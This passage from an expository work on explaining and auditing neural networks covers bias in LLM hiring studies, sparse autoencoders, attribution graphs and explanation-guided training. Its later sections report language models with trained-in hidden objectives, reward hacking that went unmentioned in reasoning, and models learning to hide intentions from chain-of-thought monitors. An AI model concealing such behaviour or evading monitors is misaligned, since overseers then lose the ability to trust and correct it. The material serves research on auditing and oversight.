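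In another test, the résumés had no names but included a line describing the candidate as an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 2 to 8 points on average, so removing names would not have prevented the bias. After the edit, the average gaps were between 0.3 and 2.2 points, some in the opposite direction.

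Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige, region or academic focus, although they chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. They consider the edit their best evidence that the models responded to race, because it used a direction computed from other signals of race and still reduced the effect of the colleges.

That is a reasonable inference, but it assumes that the direction represents race and little else. Concept vectors often mix a concept with things that accompany it, so editing a direction that separates Black names from White ones could also remove the influence of associations with income or education. The change in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rates is a reason to take this possibility seriously. As a control, edits of the same size along unrelated directions would help show whether any comparable disturbance reduces the gap.

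A successful edit also does not prove that the remaining decision rests on merit. It equalises two groups along the directions the researchers chose, but the model could still penalise older applicants or reward a fashionable résumé format. After the edit, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B treated Black and White candidates almost equally, yet one model selected 33% of candidates for interview and the other 67%. Equal rates between the groups do not show which model's standard, if either, was right for the job.

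### Why résumé studies disagree

Studies from 2026 report biases of different sizes and in different directions, partly because they tested different models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 matched pairs of candidates each. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points and male names by 1.9. A large field experiment with American employers found a similar racial gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names. The later models showed either no significant gap or a preference for Black names (up to 3.0 points) and for female names (up to 5.8). The newest OpenAI model in the study, GPT-5.4-mini, had no significant gap for race or gender.

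Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align their models first reversed the old bias and then reduced the reversal. The study included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence for this trend. The racial gaps it found may be smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found because its prompts gave only the employer, job title, location and date, with no description of company culture. A model that shows no gap with these prompts could still show one with more detailed prompts.

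The direction of bias can also depend on what the model is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, and found that they were more likely to hire women and generally rated them as more qualified. When asked what salary to offer, most of the same models offered women less. An audit that asked only one of these questions would have found bias in only one direction.

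*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) also found that models estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men. The male and female résumés listed the same work history, education and skills, but their wording differed as well as their names and pronouns. The male versions used words such as "technical lead" and the female versions words such as "people manager".

To separate the effects, Keita and colleagues exchanged the descriptions between the male and female versions of 300 résumés. The male-coded wording raised the estimate for all four models in both recruiter roles. A male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four of these eight cases, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. They had no significant effect on GPT-4o-mini's estimates, so its gap seems to have come mainly from the wording. An employer might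 reasonably value a technical leader differently from a people manager, so the part of the gap due to wording is harder to call a departure from merit.

The wording of a job advertisement can matter as much as that of the résumé. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models how well a job suited a candidate. Women received lower scores when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and words such as "collaborative" partly reversed this. Advertisements that asked for "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not White. Karvonen and Marks found the opposite, but the models here were smaller and the profiles stated the candidate's gender or race outright. In the gender experiment, the job titles changed along with the wording, so the models may have responded partly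 to the type of job.

The studies agree more closely on the effect of instructions. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format, put male and female names on them, and gave them to five models. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard the name and gender made no meaningful difference, but replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the gap. The placeholders also led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of the résumés that had them.

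Removing names works only if nothing else in the résumé reveals the applicant's group, as the college test showed. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) examined about 10,000 applications from real candidates, with names and other personal details removed. GPT-4o scored 77% of Asian applicants, 69% of White applicants and 66% of Black applicants at or above the median. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing hiring model, and they reported smaller racial gaps for their own product. The candidates had different careers, so the gaps could reflect qualifications, remaining clues to race or both. Matched résumés avoid this ambiguity because the qualifications stay the same.

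## Reading a model's internal features

Affine concept editing removes a concept that researchers have already chosen, such as race. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to discover which concepts a network uses by explaining its decisions through the internal parts that compute them. A typical neuron in a language model, the unit that produces a single number in an activation, responds to several unrelated things, so knowing that it was active explains little. Researchers therefore look for more meaningful parts, which they call features. These internal features differ from the input features, such as pixels or words, that a heatmap scores.

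### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

where *x* is the activation. Each *v* is a direction of length 1, which represents one internal feature, and *f*(*x*) measures how active that feature is. The constant *b* is the same for every input, and ε(*x*) is the error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Their autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the activation had numbers. Training penalises large errors and large values of *f*, so only a few features are active for any one input.

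Suppose a layer's activation has two numbers and an autoencoder has learned three directions: (0.6, 0.8), which is active in medical text; (1, 0), active in text about women; and (0, 1), active in text about teaching. For a nurse's biography, the activation is (1.8, 1.7). With *b* = 0, the autoencoder approximates this as 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) = (1.7, 1.6), with an error of (0.1, 0.1). To remove the feature for women, a researcher changes the 0.5 to 0 and keeps everything else, including the error. The activation becomes (1.3, 1.7).

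The autoencoder learns these directions without labels. A person or a language model then names each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Unlike a linear probe, the method doesn't need examples of a concept chosen in advance, so it might reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to look for.

### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier that read biographies and decided whether the person was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, as the source of the X-ray did in the COVID-19 data. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

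1. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the features with the largest effects. The estimate uses a version of integrated gradients.
2. Have a person read the text that activates each of these features and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased data, with those features still removed.

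The first step found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including one that promoted words associated with women in women's biographies. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table also shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, where 50% means no relation.

| Classifier | Right about profession | Matches gender | Right about profession, worst group |
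|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mainly learned to recognise gender. Removing the features made the classifier almost as good as one trained on balanced data, which is strong evidence that the shortcut depended on them. When the researchers tried the same procedure with neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

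However, the people who judged the features had designed the dataset, so they knew that gender was the problem. An auditor who didn't know this might have kept some of the 55 features. Swapping the names and pronouns in the biographies would probably have exposed the shortcut too, but would not have removed it.

Researchers have since used the test more widely. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a benchmark adapted from SHIFT, which scores autoencoders by how cleanly they separate a spurious attribute from the intended one. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the biography test on three language models, using a different method to rank features. The resulting classifiers matched SHIFT's accuracy in predicting profession, and their answers were again almost unrelated to gender.

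### A race feature in clinical notes

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for a shortcut that nobody had planted. They searched two of Google's Gemma-2 language models for the internal feature that best predicted whether a hospital discharge summary described a Black or a White patient. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

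The feature Ahsan and Wallace found responded to phrases such as "African American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients. It also responded to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. To find out whether it influenced decisions, they made it more active while the models judged whether 500 patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Doing the same with a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written reasoning cited race.

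The experiment shows that the feature affects the output, but the feature mixes race with crime and drug use. Strengthening it may have made a patient seem more violent through those associations, even if a mention of race alone would not have done so.

Removing the feature reduced stereotypes in a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. The share fell to 64% with an instruction to avoid stereotypes and to 46% with the feature removed. Removing the feature worked less well in more realistic tasks based on patients' notes.

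### Wrong labels and simpler methods

An auditor who decides which features are relevant relies on the features' labels. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature that a public database labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to surgical replacements, such as new heart valves. An auditor who trusted the label might have removed a medically relevant feature.

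Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found similar errors. A feature that identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989 had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another had an accurate label but worked well only in English, detecting the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences and 0.64 after they were translated into French.

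The main experiment used 113 datasets to test whether classifiers that used a few autoencoder features outperformed simpler methods (ordinary probes and other standard classifiers). The autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage, even when the training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. They usually did worse when the test text differed from the training text.

Predicting a known label is a somewhat unfair test of a tool meant for finding unknown concepts, but the same study also includes an example of the intended use. In a dataset of text written by people and by ChatGPT, a single autoencoder feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The feature responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation, which led the researchers to check the data and find a shortcut. The ChatGPT passages were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The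 researchers later found that an ordinary probe could have revealed the same shortcut. When they ran it on a large collection of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

Sparse autoencoders have a problem similar to the one the 2018 sanity checks found in heatmaps. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which either the directions or the pattern of active features was random. The random versions scored almost as well on how interpretable their features seemed (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). These results show that a plausible label and a successful edit are weaker evidence than they seem, though they don't prove that trained features are meaningless. SHIFT's comparisons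 did not include a random autoencoder.

Even accurate labels leave part of the activation unexplained. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used, this error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. A shortcut could remain in the error, which has no label and which SHIFT does not remove.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active features does not explain how they combine to produce an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a more interpretable replacement for part of the model, with 30 million features. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how strongly each one influenced the others and the answer. It also includes error nodes for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. Because the graph describes the replacement,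 the researchers check it by suppressing features in the original model.

In one example, the prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache. The model had to choose one more symptom to ask about and chose visual disturbances. According to the graph, the pregnancy and the blood pressure activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication not named in the prompt. Those features then activated others for the symptoms of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model chose appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

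A doctor could accept every step of this account as relevant, so the example comes close to showing a decision made on merit. But the graph covers one simple case and only part of the computation. In another case, the model sensibly asked a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether it had weighed the possible diagnoses against each other.

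The graphs can also contradict a model's own description of how it reached an answer. When asked for 36 + 59, the model answered 95. The graph showed two parallel calculations: one estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other determined that it must end in 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

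That mismatch is harmless, but another example involved the kind of influence that hint tests measure. The user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and suggested that the result was 4. The model's reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that this number came from dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one.

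Lindsey and colleagues had a clear idea of what they would find here, so the case does not show that a graph would expose an unexpected influence. They report that graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also does not explain attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, so the graph could not show why the model used the hint.

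### Audits for hidden objectives

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a hidden goal and asked people to find it. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model's training documents listed supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The researchers trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases.

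*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that searched for the objective found it. Lindsey and colleagues, who already knew the objective, later studied the model with attribution graphs. A feature for the reward-model biases was active in all 100 chat prompts they tried, whatever the subject. When they suppressed this feature and related ones, the probability that the model would add an unrequested verse about its own poem fell from about 48% to about 12%.

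A contest between four teams is too small to show how much each auditing tool helps. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models to audit. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to admit it. The investigator could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The table gives some of the average success rates.

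| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs access to activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue pieces of text | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | No | 51.6% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three successful tools used a second language model to generate many varied prompts. Without the second model, they were no better than ordinary chat. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one type of model, made almost no difference for another, and lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points for the other two. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type.

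Autoencoder features did help in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this through ordinary chat in only 1 of 16 runs. With the features, the investigator discovered it in 8 runs, using features about regulation to choose questions. Having the model continue text revealed it in 15 runs. In another case, features about programming contests pointed towards a model's habit of faking solutions to programming tests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed it.

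These success rates may not apply to ordinary shortcuts. Text continuation worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and such models can reproduce those documents. A network that learns a shortcut from hospital records has no description of the shortcut to reproduce.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested a more realistic medical case. They trained models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients, and had an AI auditor examine 163 of them. For the racial bias, the auditor did better with each of the three internal tools, including autoencoder features, than by questioning the model and reading its reasoning. For the age bias, pushing the activations towards honesty made the auditor less successful. Without internal tools, the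 auditor did much better on models whose written reasoning often cited the bias.

### Recovering a known decision rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether internal tools reveal which inputs matter. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each decision depended on one to four of ten listed facts, and the researchers knew which ones. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give false explanations that cited irrelevant facts, and some to give no explanation.

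An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the results of one tool, and had to predict the rest. The table gives its accuracy.

| Information added to the ten decisions | Models without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
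| Relevance patching, a related method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing, as in attribution graphs | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

A truthful explanation was the most useful information, but an auditor doesn't know in advance whether an explanation is truthful. The gradient-based methods helped in every setting, while autoencoders and circuit tracing did not. Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason in the scores each tool gave the ten facts. Gradient scores separated the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones with an AUC above 0.79, but autoencoder scores did no better than chance. The autoencoder features mostly reflected which facts the model had read rather than which ones it used, a weakness that linear probes share.

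The autoencoders were ready-made, so they may have lacked features for the planted rules. The way researchers plant a rule can also affect the results. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens, another internal tool, then improved most on the models whose abilities had recovered most.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

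Planted behaviours may be unusually easy for internal tools to find. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked instead for strange behaviour that arose on its own when language models answered real users' prompts. In one case, a Gemma model misread a line of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The code used the names "max" and "min" for two values that were not the maximum and minimum. When the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts.

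They collected many such counterfactual tests and gave another AI model the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt. The model then estimated whether the change would affect the behaviour. In some trials, it could also consult a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words, but none of the three improved its predictions. The tools usually detected both the behaviour and the part of the prompt being changed, but rarely indicated that one caused the other. One of the tools that describe activations in words explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour.

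Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same kinds of tools had done better in earlier audits. A planted behaviour often activates features unrelated to the prompt, as when features for reward-model biases are active in a conversation about law schools. An investigator can find it by looking for what seems out of place. Something in the prompt, such as a misleading name, usually causes a natural behaviour, and the relevant feature is harder to pick out because features for everything else in the prompt are active too. A hospital's tag on an X-ray would be hard to pick out for the same reason.

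In the experiment, the tools could only read activations, because changing activations would have come close to running the counterfactual test itself. The results are therefore not evidence against methods like SHIFT, which remove a feature and measure how the output changes.

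## Training a model until its explanations look right

SHIFT repairs a classifier by deleting the internal features that a person judged irrelevant. Developers can also keep the whole network and train it until its explanations improve, which researchers call explanation-guided learning. For example, if a pneumonia network's heatmaps mark a hospital's tag, developers can penalise the network during training whenever a heatmap marks anything outside the lungs.

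### How the penalty works

Ordinary training reduces only the error on the labels, called the task loss. Explanation-guided learning adds a second term:

L = L_task + λ × L_explanation

The explanation loss measures how much a heatmap differs from a mask, which outlines the part of the image that ought to matter. λ controls how much this difference counts. Most versions use a gradient-based heatmap, because training has to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the heatmap.

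Developers hope the added term will make the network rely on the lungs, but the term depends only on the heatmap. A network can sometimes change its heatmap without changing any of its decisions, so its heatmaps may improve even if it does not rely on the lungs.

Suppose a network's output is 0.9*t* + 0.1*c*, where *t* is the brightness of the tag (0 if absent, 1 if present) and *c* is the cloudiness of the lungs. The gradient is 0.9 for the tag and 0.1 for the lungs, so 90% of the heatmap lies outside the lungs. If the explanation loss equals this share and its weight λ is 0.5, the penalty adds 0.45 to the total loss.

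A second network replaces *t* with a switch like the one in the impossibility theorem example. The switch stays at 0 for a faint tag and at 1 for a bright one, and rises steeply in between. In every training image *t* is either 0 or 1, so the second network has the same outputs and task loss as the first. But the switch is flat at both values, so the gradient for the tag is 0. The whole heatmap therefore lies in the lungs and the penalty disappears, even though pasting a tag onto an X-ray still raises the output by 0.9.

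Training could also reduce the penalty as intended, by making the network rely more on the lungs. But if the tag predicts the label better than the lungs do, relying more on the lungs raises the task loss, while the switch does not. Integrated gradients would still expose the switch, because with a baseline of zero they give the tag a score of 0.9.

### Three shortcuts behind pictures of clothes

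Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether better heatmaps go with better decisions. They pasted small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags onto photographs of animals and vehicles, and trained networks on 20,000 of these images to sort the items into ten classes. They planted three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a background that tended to accompany a certain item, and a colour cast over the whole image. In training, the shortcut matched the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. On the main test set it matched in only 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

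The researchers had built the images themselves, so they could compute an exact mask of each item. They used the masks in four penalties.

| Objective | What it adds to the loss | Uses a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | The share of the heatmap outside the mask | Yes |
| Alignment | 1 minus the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the mask | Yes |
| Sufficiency | The classification error when the item appears alone on a plain background | No |
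| Uncertainty | The distance between the output and an even guess when the item is covered | No |

The heatmap objectives increased the share of importance inside the mask by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised average accuracy on the main test set by at most 1.6 points. The objectives that altered the training images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, and nearly all of this gain came from sufficiency. The gains were largest where the shortcut was strongest, and no objective helped noticeably where the shortcut was weak or absent.

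Sufficiency worked best against the corner square and the strongly correlated backgrounds, because a plain background removes both. It helped less against the colour cast, which also tints the item. The heatmap objectives compared better with it there, though their gains were still small.

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested directly what each network relied on. They measured its accuracy on images that contained only the item and subtracted its accuracy on images that contained only the shortcut. A network that is right 40% of the time with the item alone and 90% of the time with the shortcut alone scores −50 points. Sufficiency raised this score more reliably than either heatmap objective.

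The heatmaps therefore improved much more than the decisions. The accuracy gains may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose λ by the network's accuracy on the test set where the shortcut no longer worked. A developer whose data all contain the shortcut could not choose λ this way.

The improvement also depended on which explanation method the researchers used to measure it. They had trained against the plain gradient, and the heatmaps of two related methods, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, improved in much the same way. LIME, SHAP and a method that covers one patch at a time improved less. One would expect this if training had partly adjusted the gradients instead of the decisions. But integrated gradients would have exposed the simple switch described above, so the networks probably did not use exactly that switch.

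### Whether the new explanations are faithful

A developer might accept a small gain in accuracy if the training at least left the explanations faithful. To measure this, Dembinsky and colleagues hid pixels in stages, once starting with those the explanation ranked highest and once with those it ranked lowest. At each stage they checked whether the network still gave its original answer. The score is

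DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

where *n* is the number of stages. *Mᵢ* is 1 if the answer survives stage *i* when the highest-ranked pixels go first, and 0 if it does not. *Lᵢ* is the same for the reverse order. The cubed fraction makes the early stages count most.

Suppose there are four stages, and the answer changes as soon as the top-ranked quarter of the pixels is removed. When the pixels are removed in reverse order, the answer changes only at the last stage. The score is then 1 + 0.42 + 0.13, or about 1.55. If the order makes no difference, the score is 0.

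None of the objectives raised this score consistently. With the strongest background shortcut, the sufficiency objective improved accuracy and made the network rely more on the item, yet the score fell for all six explanation methods. With the strongest corner square, combining the four objectives improved accuracy, reliance on the item and the heatmaps, but the explanations again became less faithful.

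The researchers interpret the second case to mean that training moved the heatmaps towards the item more than it moved the network's decisions. The original heatmaps could be very faithful because they marked the square the network was using. If this is right, an auditor who inspected the network after training would get less warning of any remaining reliance on the square. The evidence is only suggestive, because the score also fell under sufficiency, which never penalises a heatmap, and because the score depends on how the researchers hide the pixels.

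### Training on written reasoning

Training can affect a language model's written reasoning in a similar way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the grader could see the model's reasoning. The shortcuts here were reward hacks, or solutions that earn a high score without properly doing the task, such as code written only to pass the tests.

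The run did not contribute to any released model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would have been 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed hacks would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

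In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grader, and the amount the model wrote about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that showing the reasoning to the grader changed what the model wrote. It is weaker evidence about why hacking increased, since hacking may simply increase as a model gets better at earning reward. At the end, the model still mentioned most of the hacks in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning remained useful.

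OpenAI had earlier tested this kind of training. *CoT Monitoring* reports that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could catch reward hacking by reading a stronger model's reasoning, and that this could work far better than checking only its actions and outputs. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, light training produced more capable and better-behaved models, but under heavier training the models learned to hide their intentions in the reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this result in *The Most Forbidden Technique* and quotes the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who says that people had expected it since at least 2023.

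Developers can also expose a model's reasoning to the reward by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This exposure does not prove that the models learned to conceal anything. But an auditor who plans to rely on a model's reasoning should find out whether training ever rewarded or penalised that reasoning, and could use the hint test to estimate how much the reasoning leaves out.

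### Five ways to repair a network

Evidence from image classifiers is more hopeful. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of repairing the biased networks they had tested SpRAy on. Most of the methods group the training images by class and shortcut, so that images of sick patients without a tag, for example, form one group.

| Method | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from every group | Group labels for some images |
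| Group DRO | Retrains the network with more weight on the groups where it does worst | Group labels for all images |
| P-ClArC | Moves every activation to the same point along the shortcut's concept vector | Group labels for some images |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the shortcut's concept vector | Group labels for some images |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Retrains the network with edited images added to the data | A teacher who judges the edits |

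Delzer and Bender found that the last three, which use explanation techniques, generally did better than the first two. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent.

The conditions put the first two methods at a disadvantage. Deep feature reweighting needs groups of equal size, so it could use at most 32 training images in the strictest datasets, which had eight exceptions to the shortcut in each class. Group DRO gives extra weight to images that were so few here that a network could memorise them. Both methods have worked well in other studies, where even the smallest groups contained hundreds of images.

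RR-ClArC is itself a form of explanation-guided learning. In its basic form, the loss is

L = L_task + λ × (∇h(a) · v)²

where *v* is the shortcut's concept vector and ∇h(a) · v is the sensitivity that TCAV measures. In principle a network could flatten this gradient and keep the shortcut, as with the tag and the switch. But the penalty is aimed at one named shortcut and does not need a mask, so it can be used against a colour cast that covers the whole image. It works only as well as the concept vector represents the shortcut.

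### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses explanations to create new training examples. It has four steps:

1. A generative model edits each training image until the classifier's answer changes, as it did with the smiling faces and the watermark.
2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, decides whether the edited image really belongs to the new class.
3. If it does not, the edit changed only something irrelevant, and the image joins the training set with its original label. The other edited images are discarded, because they would mostly enlarge groups that are already big.
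4. The developers retrain the classifier on the larger set and repeat the process if necessary.

Suppose a training set contains 400 sick and 400 healthy patients, and the tag appears on 392 of the sick and 8 of the healthy, so 98% of patients with a tag are sick. The generative model edits all 800 images. In 300 of the sick patients' images it only erases the tag, and in 300 of the healthy patients' images it only adds one. The teacher gives these 600 images their original labels because the lungs have not changed. The enlarged set has 392 sick and 308 healthy patients with a tag, so only 56% of patients with a tag are now sick.

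A network that still relied on the tag would now make many errors on its own training data, so the ordinary task loss discourages the shortcut. The loss does not reward better-looking explanations. In this respect, counterfactual knowledge distillation resembles sufficiency, the most successful objective in the clothing experiment, which also changed the training images. Unlike sufficiency, it does not need a mask for every image.

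The method can also work when the shortcut correctly predicts the label of every training image, because it creates images in which the shortcut fails. Bender and colleagues showed this in earlier work. The other four methods cannot be used in that situation.

Developers also need to know when to stop. In the strictest datasets, only two validation images in each class went against the shortcut, so validation accuracy was a poor guide. Counterfactual knowledge distillation also measures feedback accuracy, the share of edits that the teacher agrees have changed the class. In the example it is 200 out of 800, or 25%, and it should rise as the network learns to rely on the lungs. A high figure is reassuring only if the generative model can produce the relevant edit. If the model cannot reproduce the faint trace of a particular scanner, for instance, its edits will never reveal that a network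 depends on that trace.

The method's first place warrants caution, partly because Bender helped develop both the method and the generative model it used. The teacher was also a network trained on balanced data, which gave the method indirect access to unbiased examples that the developers of a real medical system might not have. A human teacher would have to judge hundreds of edited images in each round, and the number grows quickly when there are more than two classes.

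## Whether verification needs explanations

The argument for explanations includes the strong claim that, without one, nobody can verify that a network decides on merit. If so, people have to keep trying to improve explanations, however badly the current ones do in tests. Otherwise, thorough testing of the network itself might be enough.

### Performance and behaviour

Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that without explanations, people can only measure a network's performance and monitor its behaviour, not reason about what it has learned. One of their examples is a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers, which players use to hit the ball. The researchers looked at the games behind these heatmaps and saw that the network moved the ball to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table to keep it rolling over the switch. A real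 pinball machine would probably end the game after a few strong nudges.

This trick did not show in the score, but anyone who watched a game closely could have seen that the network never used the flippers. A performance measure, such as a score or an accuracy figure, summarises behaviour, which includes every output for every input. The heatmaps were useful because they gave the researchers a reason to look at the behaviour.

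Merit, in the sense used here, is a property of behaviour. A feature influences a decision if changing that feature alone can change the output. Someone who could run a network on every possible input would therefore know which features influence it without any explanation. In practice there are too many inputs to test. Even a patch of ten by ten pixels with 256 shades of grey has 256¹⁰⁰ possible versions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verification therefore does not need explanations in principle, but it may need them in practice if nothing else narrows the search.

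People who care about the process as well as the outcome could object to this definition. Suppose a hiring model infers an applicant's race, adds a point because of it in one layer and subtracts the same point in the next. Its output never depends on race, so no test of its behaviour would reveal the inference, and only an account of the computation could.

### Reliability without explanations

Some philosophers think that a proven record can justify relying on a system that nobody can explain. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) summarises the position of one of them, Alex John London: medical knowledge is uncertain and incomplete, and physicians often cannot explain why a treatment works, so proven accuracy is the most important quality of a medical AI system. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain.

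Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and much of the tissue around it, because in theory removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was wrong.

From this point of view, even the pneumonia system that rated patients with asthma as low-risk is not clearly flawed. The asthma rule is dangerous if a hospital uses the system to decide who needs close attention, but it is correct if the purpose is to predict who will die under the usual care, because that care includes close attention for these patients. To judge whether a use is safe, the hospital has to know what the model is for and test it for that purpose, as well as read the rule.

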